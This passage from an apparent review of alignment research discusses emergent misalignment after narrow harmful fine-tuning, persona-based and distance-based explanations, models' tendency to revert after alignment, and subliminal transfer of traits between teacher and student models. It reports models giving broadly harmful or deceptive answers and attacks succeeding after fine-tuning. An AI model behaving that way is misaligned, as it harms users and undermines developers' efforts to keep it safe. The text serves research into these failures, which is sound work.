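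The training recipe may partly explain the low count of two in 12. Schreiber and Goldstein updated the open models 43 times, on batches of 128 examples. The original recipe for GPT-4o used batches of four, or about 1,500 updates for 6,000 examples. Betley's group found the effect in a model with 32 billion weights, and others have found it in models of that size with different datasets and training methods.

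Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply. Across the seven runs with an effect, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. Misalignment appeared late relative to learning the task but not necessarily late in the run, since step 8 is only a fifth of the way through. Some misalignment may also have been present earlier but too small to reach significance. Still, any explanation has to fit the order of events, in which the models learned the narrow task first and changed broadly when they had little of it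 left to learn.

### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) attributes the broad change to what insecure code implies about its writer. It starts from the view that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. The paper predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request, including in traits the example does not show.

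Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, and malicious people tend to be malicious in other ways too. If D is a set of independent examples, with requests $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a malicious character z as

$$\frac{P(z\mid D)}{P(\text{not }z\mid D)}=\frac{P(z)}{P(\text{not }z)}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,z)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{not }z)}$$

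Suppose the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious before fine-tuning, and a malicious character is five times as likely as any other to answer each request with insecure code. After three such examples, the odds that it is malicious are 1/99 × 5³, or about 1.26 to 1, which is a probability of 56%. If the user had asked for insecure code, an honest character would be about as likely to write it, so each example would multiply the odds by about one and the probability would stay near 1%. This explains why changing the request can alter the result so much even when the answers are the same. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising the child for playing a bully on stage.

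Taken literally, the calculation predicts too strong an effect. After ten independent examples, the odds would be nearly 100,000 to 1, yet 500 different examples had little effect in the original experiment, and 6,000 led to misaligned answers only some of the time. The examples are so alike that they can hardly count as independent. The code may also fit more than one kind of character. Suppose the prior is 1% malicious, 4% careless and 95% competent, and that both malicious and careless characters are five times as likely as competent ones to write each insecure answer. More examples will push the probability of the competent character towards zero but leave the 1:4 ratio between the other two unchanged, so the probability of the malicious character will approach 20%. These numbers are invented, but whenever the fine-tuning data fit two characters equally well, their relative probabilities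 stay as they were in the prior.

Fine-tuning can also bring out traits unrelated to malice. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. A person who used those names would probably have lived then. A general weakening of safety training would not explain this result.

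Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found further evidence in GPT-4o's internal activity. One pattern, the "toxic persona" feature, became stronger after harmful fine-tuning. Increasing it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which supports the claim that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already had. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their account.

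### How much behaviour personas explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network only simulates a character, as an operating system runs a program, and any goals belong to that character. At the other end, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant when doing so serves those goals. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism that chooses among personas, for instance to keep users engaged, even though no single persona has that aim.

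One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability exercise and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model gave the outcome the Assistant preferred a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced text that was meant to be the user's. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits might leak into everything the model generates, which would mean the goals still belong to the persona, but they accept that other explanations also fit. They also expect that much more post-training could make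 personas a less complete explanation.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a rival account in which fine-tuning damages the restraints post-training placed on the model, so that it returns to its default behaviour rather than taking on a new character. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment scores at the start lost more of their alignment (r = −0.60), though they caution that these models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The jailbroken comparison is harder to explain on this account, because the jailbroken model had lost more of its restraint against harmful requests but was less misaligned in several tests.

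The persona account also implies that a model that starts with a lower probability of bad AI characters should still have a lower one than other models after training on the same harmful examples. Tice's group found no meaningful protection in models pretrained on stories about well-behaved AI. The simplest version of the account fails this test, though thousands of harmful examples could overwhelm even a favourable prior.

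### Why a broad solution may be easier to reach

A model could in principle learn to give reckless financial advice without changing in any other way. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that such a narrow solution is much harder to reach than general misalignment, on measures of efficiency and stability. In the terms used earlier, this is a claim about the solution prior.

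A small linear model shows one way this could work. Describe each request by two numbers. The first is 1 for every request, and the second is s if the subject is finance and −s if it is anything else, so s measures how clearly the model represents the subject. Let the harmfulness of the answer be

$$h = b\cdot 1 + c\cdot(\pm s)$$

with b and c both zero before fine-tuning. Every fine-tuning example is about finance and calls for h = 1. Each gradient step changes b and c in proportion to the two inputs, so training ends at

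$$b=\frac{1}{1+s^2},\qquad c=\frac{s}{1+s^2}$$

On all other subjects, the harmfulness is then

$$b-cs=\frac{1-s^2}{1+s^2}$$

If s is 0.3, this comes to 0.83, so the harm spreads almost undiminished. If s is 1, it is zero. The narrow solution fits the finance examples just as well, but at s = 0.3 it requires b = 0.5 and c = 1.67, which is about 1.8 times as far from the starting point. Finance examples alone don't push gradient descent to go the extra distance, but adding harmless examples on other subjects would.

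The shared number corresponds to whatever a language model represents in much the same way for all requests. Gröger's group found that adding one constant vector per layer can produce most of the benefit of fine-tuning, which makes a broad change of this kind plausible. The fish recipes of Dubiński and colleagues fit the opposite case, a narrow change, because including harmless recipes favoured tying the harm to fish.

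### The search for a better-aligned minimum

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions in an ordinary fine-tuning run. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied only the learning rate schedule. Some runs lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it at a high value, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. A higher rate might carry the weights out of one minimum and into another.

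A useful alternative would have a training loss at least as low and better behaviour on other subjects. The group therefore took every pair of runs in which the run with the lower loss also had the higher alignment score, and found the largest difference in scores. On the original set of 24 questions, this difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With so few questions, the scores are noisy, and the largest of many noisy differences will be large by chance. The difference fell to about two points with 320 questions about harmful topics, and was about four points with 200 general questions.

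Training loss predicted behaviour much better than the schedule did. On the 320 questions, loss and alignment score correlated at 0.84, so runs that had learned the financial advice more thoroughly were more misaligned. Across other models and datasets, misalignment mostly rose gradually as the loss fell. This is hard to reconcile with a sudden late onset, although the two studies measured different things. Once a model can write insecure code, its loss can keep falling as it becomes more certain of the exact answers.

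The search does not rule out a narrow minimum. Zhang and colleagues used one model and one dataset, and trained only LoRA adapters. All the runs started from the same weights and learned from the same examples, and their loss curves looked alike by the end. The group says that the runs may have stayed in one minimum, or reached different minima that are all misaligned. Every schedule also optimised the same loss on financial questions alone, so the loss did not favour narrow harm over broad harm. If a narrow minimum existed but took up very little of the weight space, these methods would be expected to miss it.

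Schreiber and Goldstein's results give some reason to keep looking for a stable narrow solution. They found a significant effect in Llama-3.1-70B with one seed and a smaller, non-significant effect with the other. They did not compare the seeds at equal training loss, so their comparison cannot replace the test that Zhang and colleagues attempted. One could instead train on the finance data together with harmless examples until the harm was narrow, then remove the harmless examples and continue training. If the harm stayed narrow at the same loss, there would be a stable narrow solution that ordinary training fails to find.

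### Predicting harm from distance

In the linear model, if the vectors for a new request and the training request have the same length, the harmfulness of the answer to the new request equals the cosine between them. Answers are therefore most harmful for requests that the model represents similarly to the training request. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same idea on real models with 14 to 32 billion weights. The paper uses "base models" to mean chat models that had been through post-training but not yet the harmful fine-tuning.

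The researchers collected 822 real user prompts that one could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each, they recorded the original model's internal vector v(x) at the last token of the prompt, in one of the middle layers. They then computed its distance from μ, the average vector of the prompts in the harmful dataset:

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(v(x),\mu\big)$$

Another language model scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt had been closer to the training data before fine-tuning. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness, which compares their rankings, averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

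Distance probably predicts the score of a single prompt much less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. The group sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in bins of up to 20, and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts, so in a simple linear model, a correlation of −0.23 across single prompts becomes about −0.73 across bins of 20. The direction of the effect is better supported, because it appeared in all 12 combinations and across many layers.

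Some prompts could also produce more harm simply because they are open-ended. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data for the medical, financial and sports datasets. This relationship was not strong for insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole result.

Distance does not predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers could change by dozens of points, and the correlation between these changes and distance was close to zero. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Fitting this direction requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it cannot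 be used to predict them before training. The changes are also hard for the persona account to explain, because random tokens at the end of a question give little evidence about anyone's character.

### The dispute over an evil persona

Li and colleagues also reject the view that harmful fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They rewrote the bad medical advice as small computer functions that return it, and the insecure code as conversations in which someone asks for help. Models trained on the code versions were 52.5% less misaligned on average, which suggests that the format matters as well as the harmful content.

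But the format may also change what an example implies about a character. A false statement that would be bad advice if a person said it to a patient might be test data or a joke if a function returned it. The persona account could therefore predict a weaker effect too, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

For a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues took models that had received no harmful fine-tuning and made them behave badly, either with a system prompt that told them to be evil or by showing them eight harmful answers. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation between distance from the training data and harm averaged −0.75. It averaged −0.08 with the evil prompt and was +0.43 with the eight answers. The fine-tuned models were therefore more harmful near their training data, while the prompted ones showed no such pattern overall. However,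 the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in one and +0.69 in another.

This is good evidence against a persona that takes over equally in all contexts, but weaker evidence against personas in general. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear when a prompt resembles the training data. Such personas would also produce more harm at short distances. But if personas can be conditional, the persona account could fit almost any pattern. To remain testable, it has to predict which traits appear together, which cannot be predicted from distance alone.

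Li's group also questions whether emergent misalignment has one common direction inside the network. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for medical and financial misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. The rise could reflect general damage, because the experiment did not test removing a random direction as a control. The low cosine is stronger evidence that different datasets can lead to harmful behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

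### What the earlier model and the task contribute

If fine-tuning returns a model to older habits, its answers should resemble those of the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues scored how harmless both models' answers were and compared the scores question by question. The average correlation was about 0.3 on each of three sets of questions, or about 9% of the variance. The correlations were usually significant on the two larger sets but never reached significance at the 1% level on the 24 original questions.

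Even this modest overlap may not reflect specific tendencies inherited from the pretrained model, because some questions may elicit harmful answers from any model. To help separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues propose a comparison with a pretrained model from another family. If the correlation were just as high, the shared questions would explain it better than shared weights.

The internal vectors were somewhat more informative. A simple regression on the vectors from the original model's response to a prompt explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. The group also found that fine-tuning moved the vectors of training and test prompts in similar directions, especially for test prompts that had overlapped more with the training prompts beforehand. This matches the linear model and suggests that distance is predictive because similar prompts share the same update.

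Similarity could mean sharing a subject or asking for the same kind of work. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested these separately by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Harmful behaviour spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write a misleading summary. Training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

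Some tasks also leave less room for harm than others. To remove that difference, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which every task has two acceptable answers, such as the first or the last item of a sequence. They called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful. They pretrained a small network on all the tasks, trained it to give the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one subject and task. The change again spread to other subjects and, more weakly, to other tasks. It spread further when the network had learned the fine-tuning task well, though this comparison included only six tasks. When the fine-tuning task was hard, the change spread further if pretraining had included more misaligned examples.

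Fine-tuning can therefore change behaviour broadly even when the training text contains no malice or human character. But the artificial network may still have learned something like a switch between the two kinds of answer, because its alignment training had favoured the same kind everywhere. A chat model's persona could be a richer switch, with traits that go together because they went together in human writing.

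### What would separate the explanations

The competing explanations all assume that the harmful examples leave most of the model's behaviour unspecified, and that what the model learned earlier determines how it behaves in those cases. The distance account describes where the change will be strong, and the broad-solution argument describes why training does not confine it to the narrow task. Neither predicts that fine-tuning on archaic bird names would lead a model to answer that the United States has 38 states. The persona account does, but it does not clearly explain why the effect would fade with distance from the training examples unless personas depend on context.

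A useful experiment would change what the answers imply about their author while holding distance and format fixed. Two datasets could contain the same requests and equally wrong answers, but the answers would show signs of honest confusion in one and deliberate deception in the other. Li and colleagues measure distance from the prompts alone, so it would be the same for both datasets. If the models trained on them differed mainly in how much deception they showed on unrelated questions, that would favour the persona account.

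The strongest test would be to pretrain a model on a corpus in which writers of insecure code were no more malicious than anyone else, then repeat the original fine-tuning. If the persona account is right, the effects should spread much less to violence and politics. If they spread just as much, shared representations and an easy broad solution would be enough to explain the spread. Nobody could edit a web-sized corpus that precisely, but researchers could use an artificial language like the one Askin's group used to write about characters whose traits are correlated in some versions of the text and independent in others.

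## How tendencies persist, return and pass to other models

Developers often keep training a model after changing its behaviour, for instance to adapt it to a customer's task. The change may survive, fade, or give way to the earlier behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models generally tend to return to their earlier behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They define a post-trained model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than post-training did, can bring it back close to the original model.

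### Training as compression

The theory treats a language model as a compression program. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model assigns probability p, so the code length of a text is its total cross-entropy loss expressed in bits, and training that lowers the loss also shortens the code. A dataset's compression rate, γ, is its compressed length divided by its original length.

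Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree. Each response is a path through the tree, and each branch carries the probability of the responses that pass along it. A model of limited size captures only the top levels. If a model learns several datasets $D_i$ together, each branch of the combined tree carries an average weighted by size:

$$p^{D}=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

To compare datasets, the group defines a normalised compression rate, log M − γ, where M is the number of end points in the dataset's shortened tree. They interpret a lower value as better compression. The printed formula gives the opposite result, because better compression lowers γ and so raises log M − γ. The theorem supports their conclusion only if a lower rate means better compression, as their text says.

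The theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, such as pretraining text, a small one $D_2$, such as alignment data, and a still smaller perturbing dataset $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$ less well, but its compression of $D_2$ worsens $|D_1|/|D_2|$ times as much, up to constant factors. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where dataset size corresponds to stiffness and the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

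A simpler calculation shows where such a ratio can come from. Suppose the weights minimise the loss on the two datasets combined, with $L_1$ and $L_2$ as the average losses. The gradients must then cancel, so for any small change in the weights,

$$|D_1|\nabla L_1+|D_2|\nabla L_2=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta L_2\approx-\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\Delta L_1$$

If $D_1$ is 1,000 times larger than $D_2$, a change that improves $L_1$ by 0.0001 nats makes $L_2$ worse by 0.1 nats. In the group's theorem, performance on both datasets gets worse, so this argument is not their proof.

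The ratio in this calculation depends on combining the datasets, but developers train on them one after the other. A model that has just converged on alignment data is near a minimum of $L_2$ alone, where small parameter changes barely affect $L_2$, so the ratio no longer follows. Treating the data as combined also mispredicts the effect of ordinary post-training. A combined dataset of a million responses that comply with a kind of request and ten thousand that refuse it would give a refusal rate of about 1%, yet in practice a comparatively small dataset can make refusal the usual response.

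The theorem also assumes that the probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses account for much of the probability and the rest form a long tail. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, but the theorem assumes it for whole responses. A safety dataset full of near-identical refusals might have a quite different distribution from web text. Ji and colleagues identify this assumption as the theory's main limitation and call for measurements of the real distributions.

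### Resistance and rebound

Resistance, one of two effects the group tested for, means that a model is harder to move away from its pretrained distribution than back towards it. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA and BeaverTails (safety conversations). They saved three checkpoints during each run and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and vice versa.

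Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by margins ranging from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.096 (0.2268 against 0.3229). But the two directions use different target texts, and the loss on a text includes its entropy as well as the model's distance from it. If later checkpoints write less predictable answers, training on those answers would give a higher loss even without resistance. The experiment would be more convincing if it subtracted the entropy of each set of answers.

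Rebound means that the more post-training changes a model, the faster the model falls back. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desirable behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe conversations, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more desirable examples started with better scores, dropped faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial drop. In larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens), the initial drop was faster and the later decline was slower.

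Ji argues that the scores level off because the model is close to its pretrained distribution again, but they would also level off if the model had learned the new examples. A model that starts with a higher score has further to fall, which could explain the faster drop. That doesn't explain why it would end up with a lower score, but long training on film reviews might make it quicker to learn from other film reviews, including negative ones. The scores measured sentiment and safety, not distance from the pretrained model, so they cannot show that the models returned to their pretrained distribution.

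### What happens under harmless fine-tuning

A fairer test would use later training data that don't contain the old behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They compared three selections of 3,000 examples: those that produced the largest gradients in the original model, those closest to the median, and a random sample. The table shows how often attacks obtained harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, and these models' KL divergences from the pretrained and original chat models.

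| Model and selection | Successful attacks | KL, pretrained | KL, original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

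Before fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on Qwen and 3.2% on Llama. The examples that did the most damage also left the models closest to their pretrained distributions, as elasticity predicts. But those examples mostly called for very short answers, while chat models tend to write long ones, so a model might move closer to its pretrained version just by becoming terse, without regaining any particular habit.

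Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. In parts of the final layer, they did so slightly more than moderate gradients, with cosines of 0.119 against 0.104 in Qwen and 0.104 against 0.102 in Llama, but in the middle layers they did not. The group calls this evidence preliminary. Drift is not inevitable, since the behaviour of the alignment-pretraining models from Tice's group hardly changed under further training on code and multiple-choice questions.

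### Return, relearning and forgetting

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may be returning to a suppressed behaviour, learning a new one, or losing an old one. These have different causes but can give the same score on a refusal test. In this invented example, two models both refuse 30% of requests after further training:

| Model | Complies | Refuses | Writes nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
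| Base model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After post-training | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| After a return | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After forgetting | 35% | 30% | 35% |

KL divergence alone also cannot distinguish a return to the old behaviour from forgetting. The base model's divergence from the post-trained model is 1.77 nats. It falls to 0.03 after the return, but it also falls to 0.28 after forgetting, because any loss of refusals makes the model more like one that seldom refused. Evidence for a return has to include details of the old behaviour, such as its usual wording or how often the model gave each of two equally acceptable answers.

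If the later training data contain the unwanted behaviour, the model may be learning it anew. A comparison with a model that never had the behaviour can help. If 100 examples restore the behaviour in a model that once had it, but an otherwise similar model needs 1,000 to acquire it, something of the old behaviour probably survived in the first model. If both need 100, the examples are enough to explain the result. Ji's rebound experiment has no such comparison, so its rapid decline could be either a return of the old behaviour or fast learning.

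These causes also need different remedies. Mixing some safety examples into later training may be enough to prevent forgetting. It would protect less well against a return of the old behaviour, which would still be there if a developer left those examples out.

### A permanent cure that depended on length

Claims that a behaviour has gone for good need care. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct repeatedly on risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Risky advice caused emergent misalignment, as in earlier work. When they switched to safe advice, the misaligned answers mostly disappeared within about 40 examples. A second round of risky advice did not bring them back, so the model appeared immune.

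But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They do not show why length had this effect. One possible reason is that 40 long answers provide more training than 40 short ones. The evidence comes from one model and mostly from eight test questions, but it shows that an unnoticed difference between datasets can make a change in a model look permanent.

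The group also measured smaller gradients in the safe phases and suggests that a chat model may resist becoming misaligned. Length could again be part of the reason for the smaller gradients, because averaging the loss over more tokens tends to shrink them.

Askin and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in other models. Training on aligned examples from nearly any combination of subject and task reduced misaligned answers to almost zero, whichever combination had caused the misalignment. They suggest that the models' earlier safety training may make realignment easier. In that case, the models are returning to their post-trained behaviour rather than their pretrained behaviour. Ji's theory allows for this because its larger dataset can also represent most of alignment training. But researchers can test the theory only if they specify beforehand which state the model should return to.

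### Traits that pass through numbers

A tendency can also spread to another model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could acquire a teacher model's trait by training on outputs that had nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the best-known version with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B:

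- A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as cats.
- The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
- The student, a copy of the same model without the prompt about the animal, trains on 10,000 of these answers.
- The student then answers 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

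Qwen originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when training and testing both used Qwen's standard system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. These figures slightly overstate the preference, because the test counts any answer containing the letters "wolf" and some models named the wolverine.

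### The argument from one gradient step

For a teacher and student that start from the same weights, there is a mathematical reason to expect some transfer. Let the teacher's training move its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\delta$. On an unrelated input x, the teacher's output then changes by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. With a step size of ε, its weights move by

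$$\Delta\theta_S=\varepsilon J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta_S=\varepsilon\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction. If the unrelated outputs don't reflect the teacher's change, it moves at right angles to that direction instead. If the teacher also took a single step, δ is −η times the gradient of the trait's loss, so a student step partly in the teacher's direction also lowers that loss, to a first approximation.

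The result depends on both models having the same J. Suppose a trait depends on a weight $w_1$, and the number output is $w_1+w_2$. The teacher raises $w_1$ by 1, so its number output rises by 1. A student whose number output is also $w_1+w_2$ matches this by raising both weights by 0.5, so it acquires half the trait. But a student whose number output is $-w_1+w_2$ matches it by lowering $w_1$ by 0.5 and raising $w_2$ by 0.5, so it acquires the opposite of the trait. This is why Cloud's group could find transfer between copies of one model but not between independently initialised ones. It also fits Yang and Park's finding that copying the outputs of a model trained from another seed did not copy that model's ability to generalise.

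The guarantee covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that as the teacher moves further from the shared starting point, its signal becomes clearer but the student may recover a smaller part of the change.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied the later steps of training in a small digit-recognition network. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. A student with the same starting weights learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 seeds, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, though it had never trained on any.

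The student's gradient pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition on 78% of the steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that small agreements between gradients can add up, but it probably overstates their effect, because they removed the component only when it helped recognition and left it in when it hurt.

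### How a trait could hide in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that steering vectors explain the transfer in language models. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. They computed one for the teacher by averaging the changes that the prompt about the animal made to its internal vectors. The student learned a similar vector from the numbers. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and resetting the student along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.

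On this account, the shift towards cats also changes which numbers the model writes. A student with the same internal arrangement can reproduce those numbers by learning the shift, which also makes it prefer cats. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the preferences that steering could produce in the original model tended to be the ones that passed to students (rank correlation 0.75). Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect did not transfer.

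Steering a model with its own vector for a trait helped it predict number lists written by a copy of itself with that trait, but steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. This agrees with the failure of traits to transfer between different base models, though the test measured prediction, not transfer.

### When transfer occurs

Results from later experiments differ on how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA's rank and on the system prompt. With wolves and Qwen's standard prompt, the effect was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 32 and faded at high ranks. In the animals they tested, it disappeared when they trained all the weights. A student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's standard prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when tested with an empty one. Blank and colleagues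 also found transfer only with LoRA-style training, and concluded that it needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found counterexamples to both limits. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, preferences passed through numbers even with plain gradient descent on all the weights. They also passed between different models. In the table, a gain is the rise in the animal's probability over a matched control student, which trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

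| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only about 2% to 4% of students would score above every control by chance, so transfer without shared starting weights is real, but it is usually tiny. The strongest cases between Pythia models often followed long training that made the student worse at language overall. Sharing starting weights makes a large difference in Pythia. The gap was smaller in OLMo models with a billion weights, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 for different ones.

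Part of the signal may simply be how often each number comes first in the teacher's answers, rather than a hidden pattern. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions as those first numbers. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The way the numbers encode the trait evidently varies between models.

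Transfer between models was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear", so the student can learn the preference directly even if no animal appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one. Much of this transfer is therefore subliminal only in the sense that a reader of the text would miss it.

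Models also develop the ability to pass on a preference separately from the ability to acquire one. In tests with the same method, Pythia teachers taken from step 2,000 of pretraining influenced students from much later steps. Late teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000. A failed transfer between two models therefore doesn't show that the teacher's outputs are safe for other students.

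Askin and colleagues tested a more serious trait by giving Llama 3.1 8B students misaligned teachers. The students wrote their own answers, and the teacher only supplied a probability for each token. The share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 67% when the students trained on varied harmless prompts, but only to 25% when they trained on mathematics problems. In a related test with Qwen3-14B, one teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring and another to write bad sports summaries. Swapping the teachers changed where the students misbehaved, but swapping the training responses had little effect.

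In another test, the researchers deleted the misaligned responses that student models wrote during training, before the students could learn from them. These students still became about as misaligned as students trained on unfiltered responses.

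## How to trace a tendency to its source

Because a model can pick up a habit from data that contain no examples of it, searching the training data for such examples can miss the habit's source. A more reliable method is to change one part of training, keep everything else the same, and see whether the habit changes. There are three main things to change:

- **The pretraining data.** Researchers train two models from scratch on texts that differ in one respect, as Tice's group did with stories about AI. This is the most direct test of what the text contributes, and the most expensive.
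- **The fine-tuning data.** Researchers fine-tune copies of one base model on different datasets. This is much cheaper, but if the habit appears in every copy, it could come from the base model or from something the datasets share.
- **The seed.** Researchers repeat a run on the same data. The spread of the results shows how large a difference chance alone can make.

The random seed used in fine-tuning can affect one behaviour of a model more than the data does, yet have no effect on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. With three different seeds, the model scored 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0 on logic questions, but it reasoned in Greek every time. The differences in score between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe.

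### A two-by-two example

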